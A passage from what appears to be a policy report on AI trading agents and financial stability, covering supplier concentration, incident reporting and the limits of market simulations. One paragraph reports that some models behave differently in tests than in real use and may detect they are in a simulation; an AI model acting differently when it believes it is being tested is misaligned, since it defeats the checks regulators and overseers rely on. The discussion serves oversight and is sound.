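| Backup system and its capacity | Would every firm switch to the same substitute? |
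| Failures and near-misses, with times | Did several firms have the same problem at once? |

The first two rows give a simple measure of concentration. If three model providers serve 50%, 30% and 20% of firms, the chance that two randomly chosen firms use the same one is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. If all three providers run on the same cloud service, the chance that the two firms share it is 1, although each firm's list of suppliers may include only its model provider.

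Some reporting of this kind is beginning in UK finance, where the FCA will extend its rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near-misses, according to Legal 500. But firms have good reasons not to share all the data with each other. A trader who knew the loss at which other firms' agents had to sell could sell just before them and make the fall in prices worse. A list of common suppliers would also help attackers choose a target. The data should therefore go to a body that can protect it and publish only totals.

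### Simulated and deployed agents

Even with good data, simulated agents may not behave as deployed ones do. *TraderTalk* (2024), which tested whether a language model can imitate human traders, notes that researchers have no agreed way to calibrate simulations with many agents. FreedomIntelligence's *TwinMarket Financial AI Simulation* gives each virtual investor beliefs, desires and intentions, and different design choices could produce a calmer or more volatile market. A deployed agent also has private instructions, position limits and human supervisors that a regulator's copy may lack.

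Agents may also detect that they are in a simulation. Breeden acknowledged in her speech that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Replaying a famous crash is especially unreliable, so events from after the model's training make better tests. A model trained on accounts of the 6 May 2010 crash, for example, may buy when it would otherwise have sold, because those accounts report that prices recovered within minutes.

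An error in g also changes the forecast more when feedback is strong. If the simulation estimates g at 0.1 and the true value is 0.2, the forecast for a 5% shock is 5.6% instead of 6.25%. If it estimates 0.7 and the true value is 0.8, the forecast is 16.7% instead of 25%. Simulations are therefore more reliable for comparing designs, such as agents with and without a shared model, than for predicting the size of a crash. Regulators could improve them by asking firms to connect the agents they actually use, with their real instructions and limits. They could then compare the simulated reactions with the firms' decision records from the next sharp price fall.
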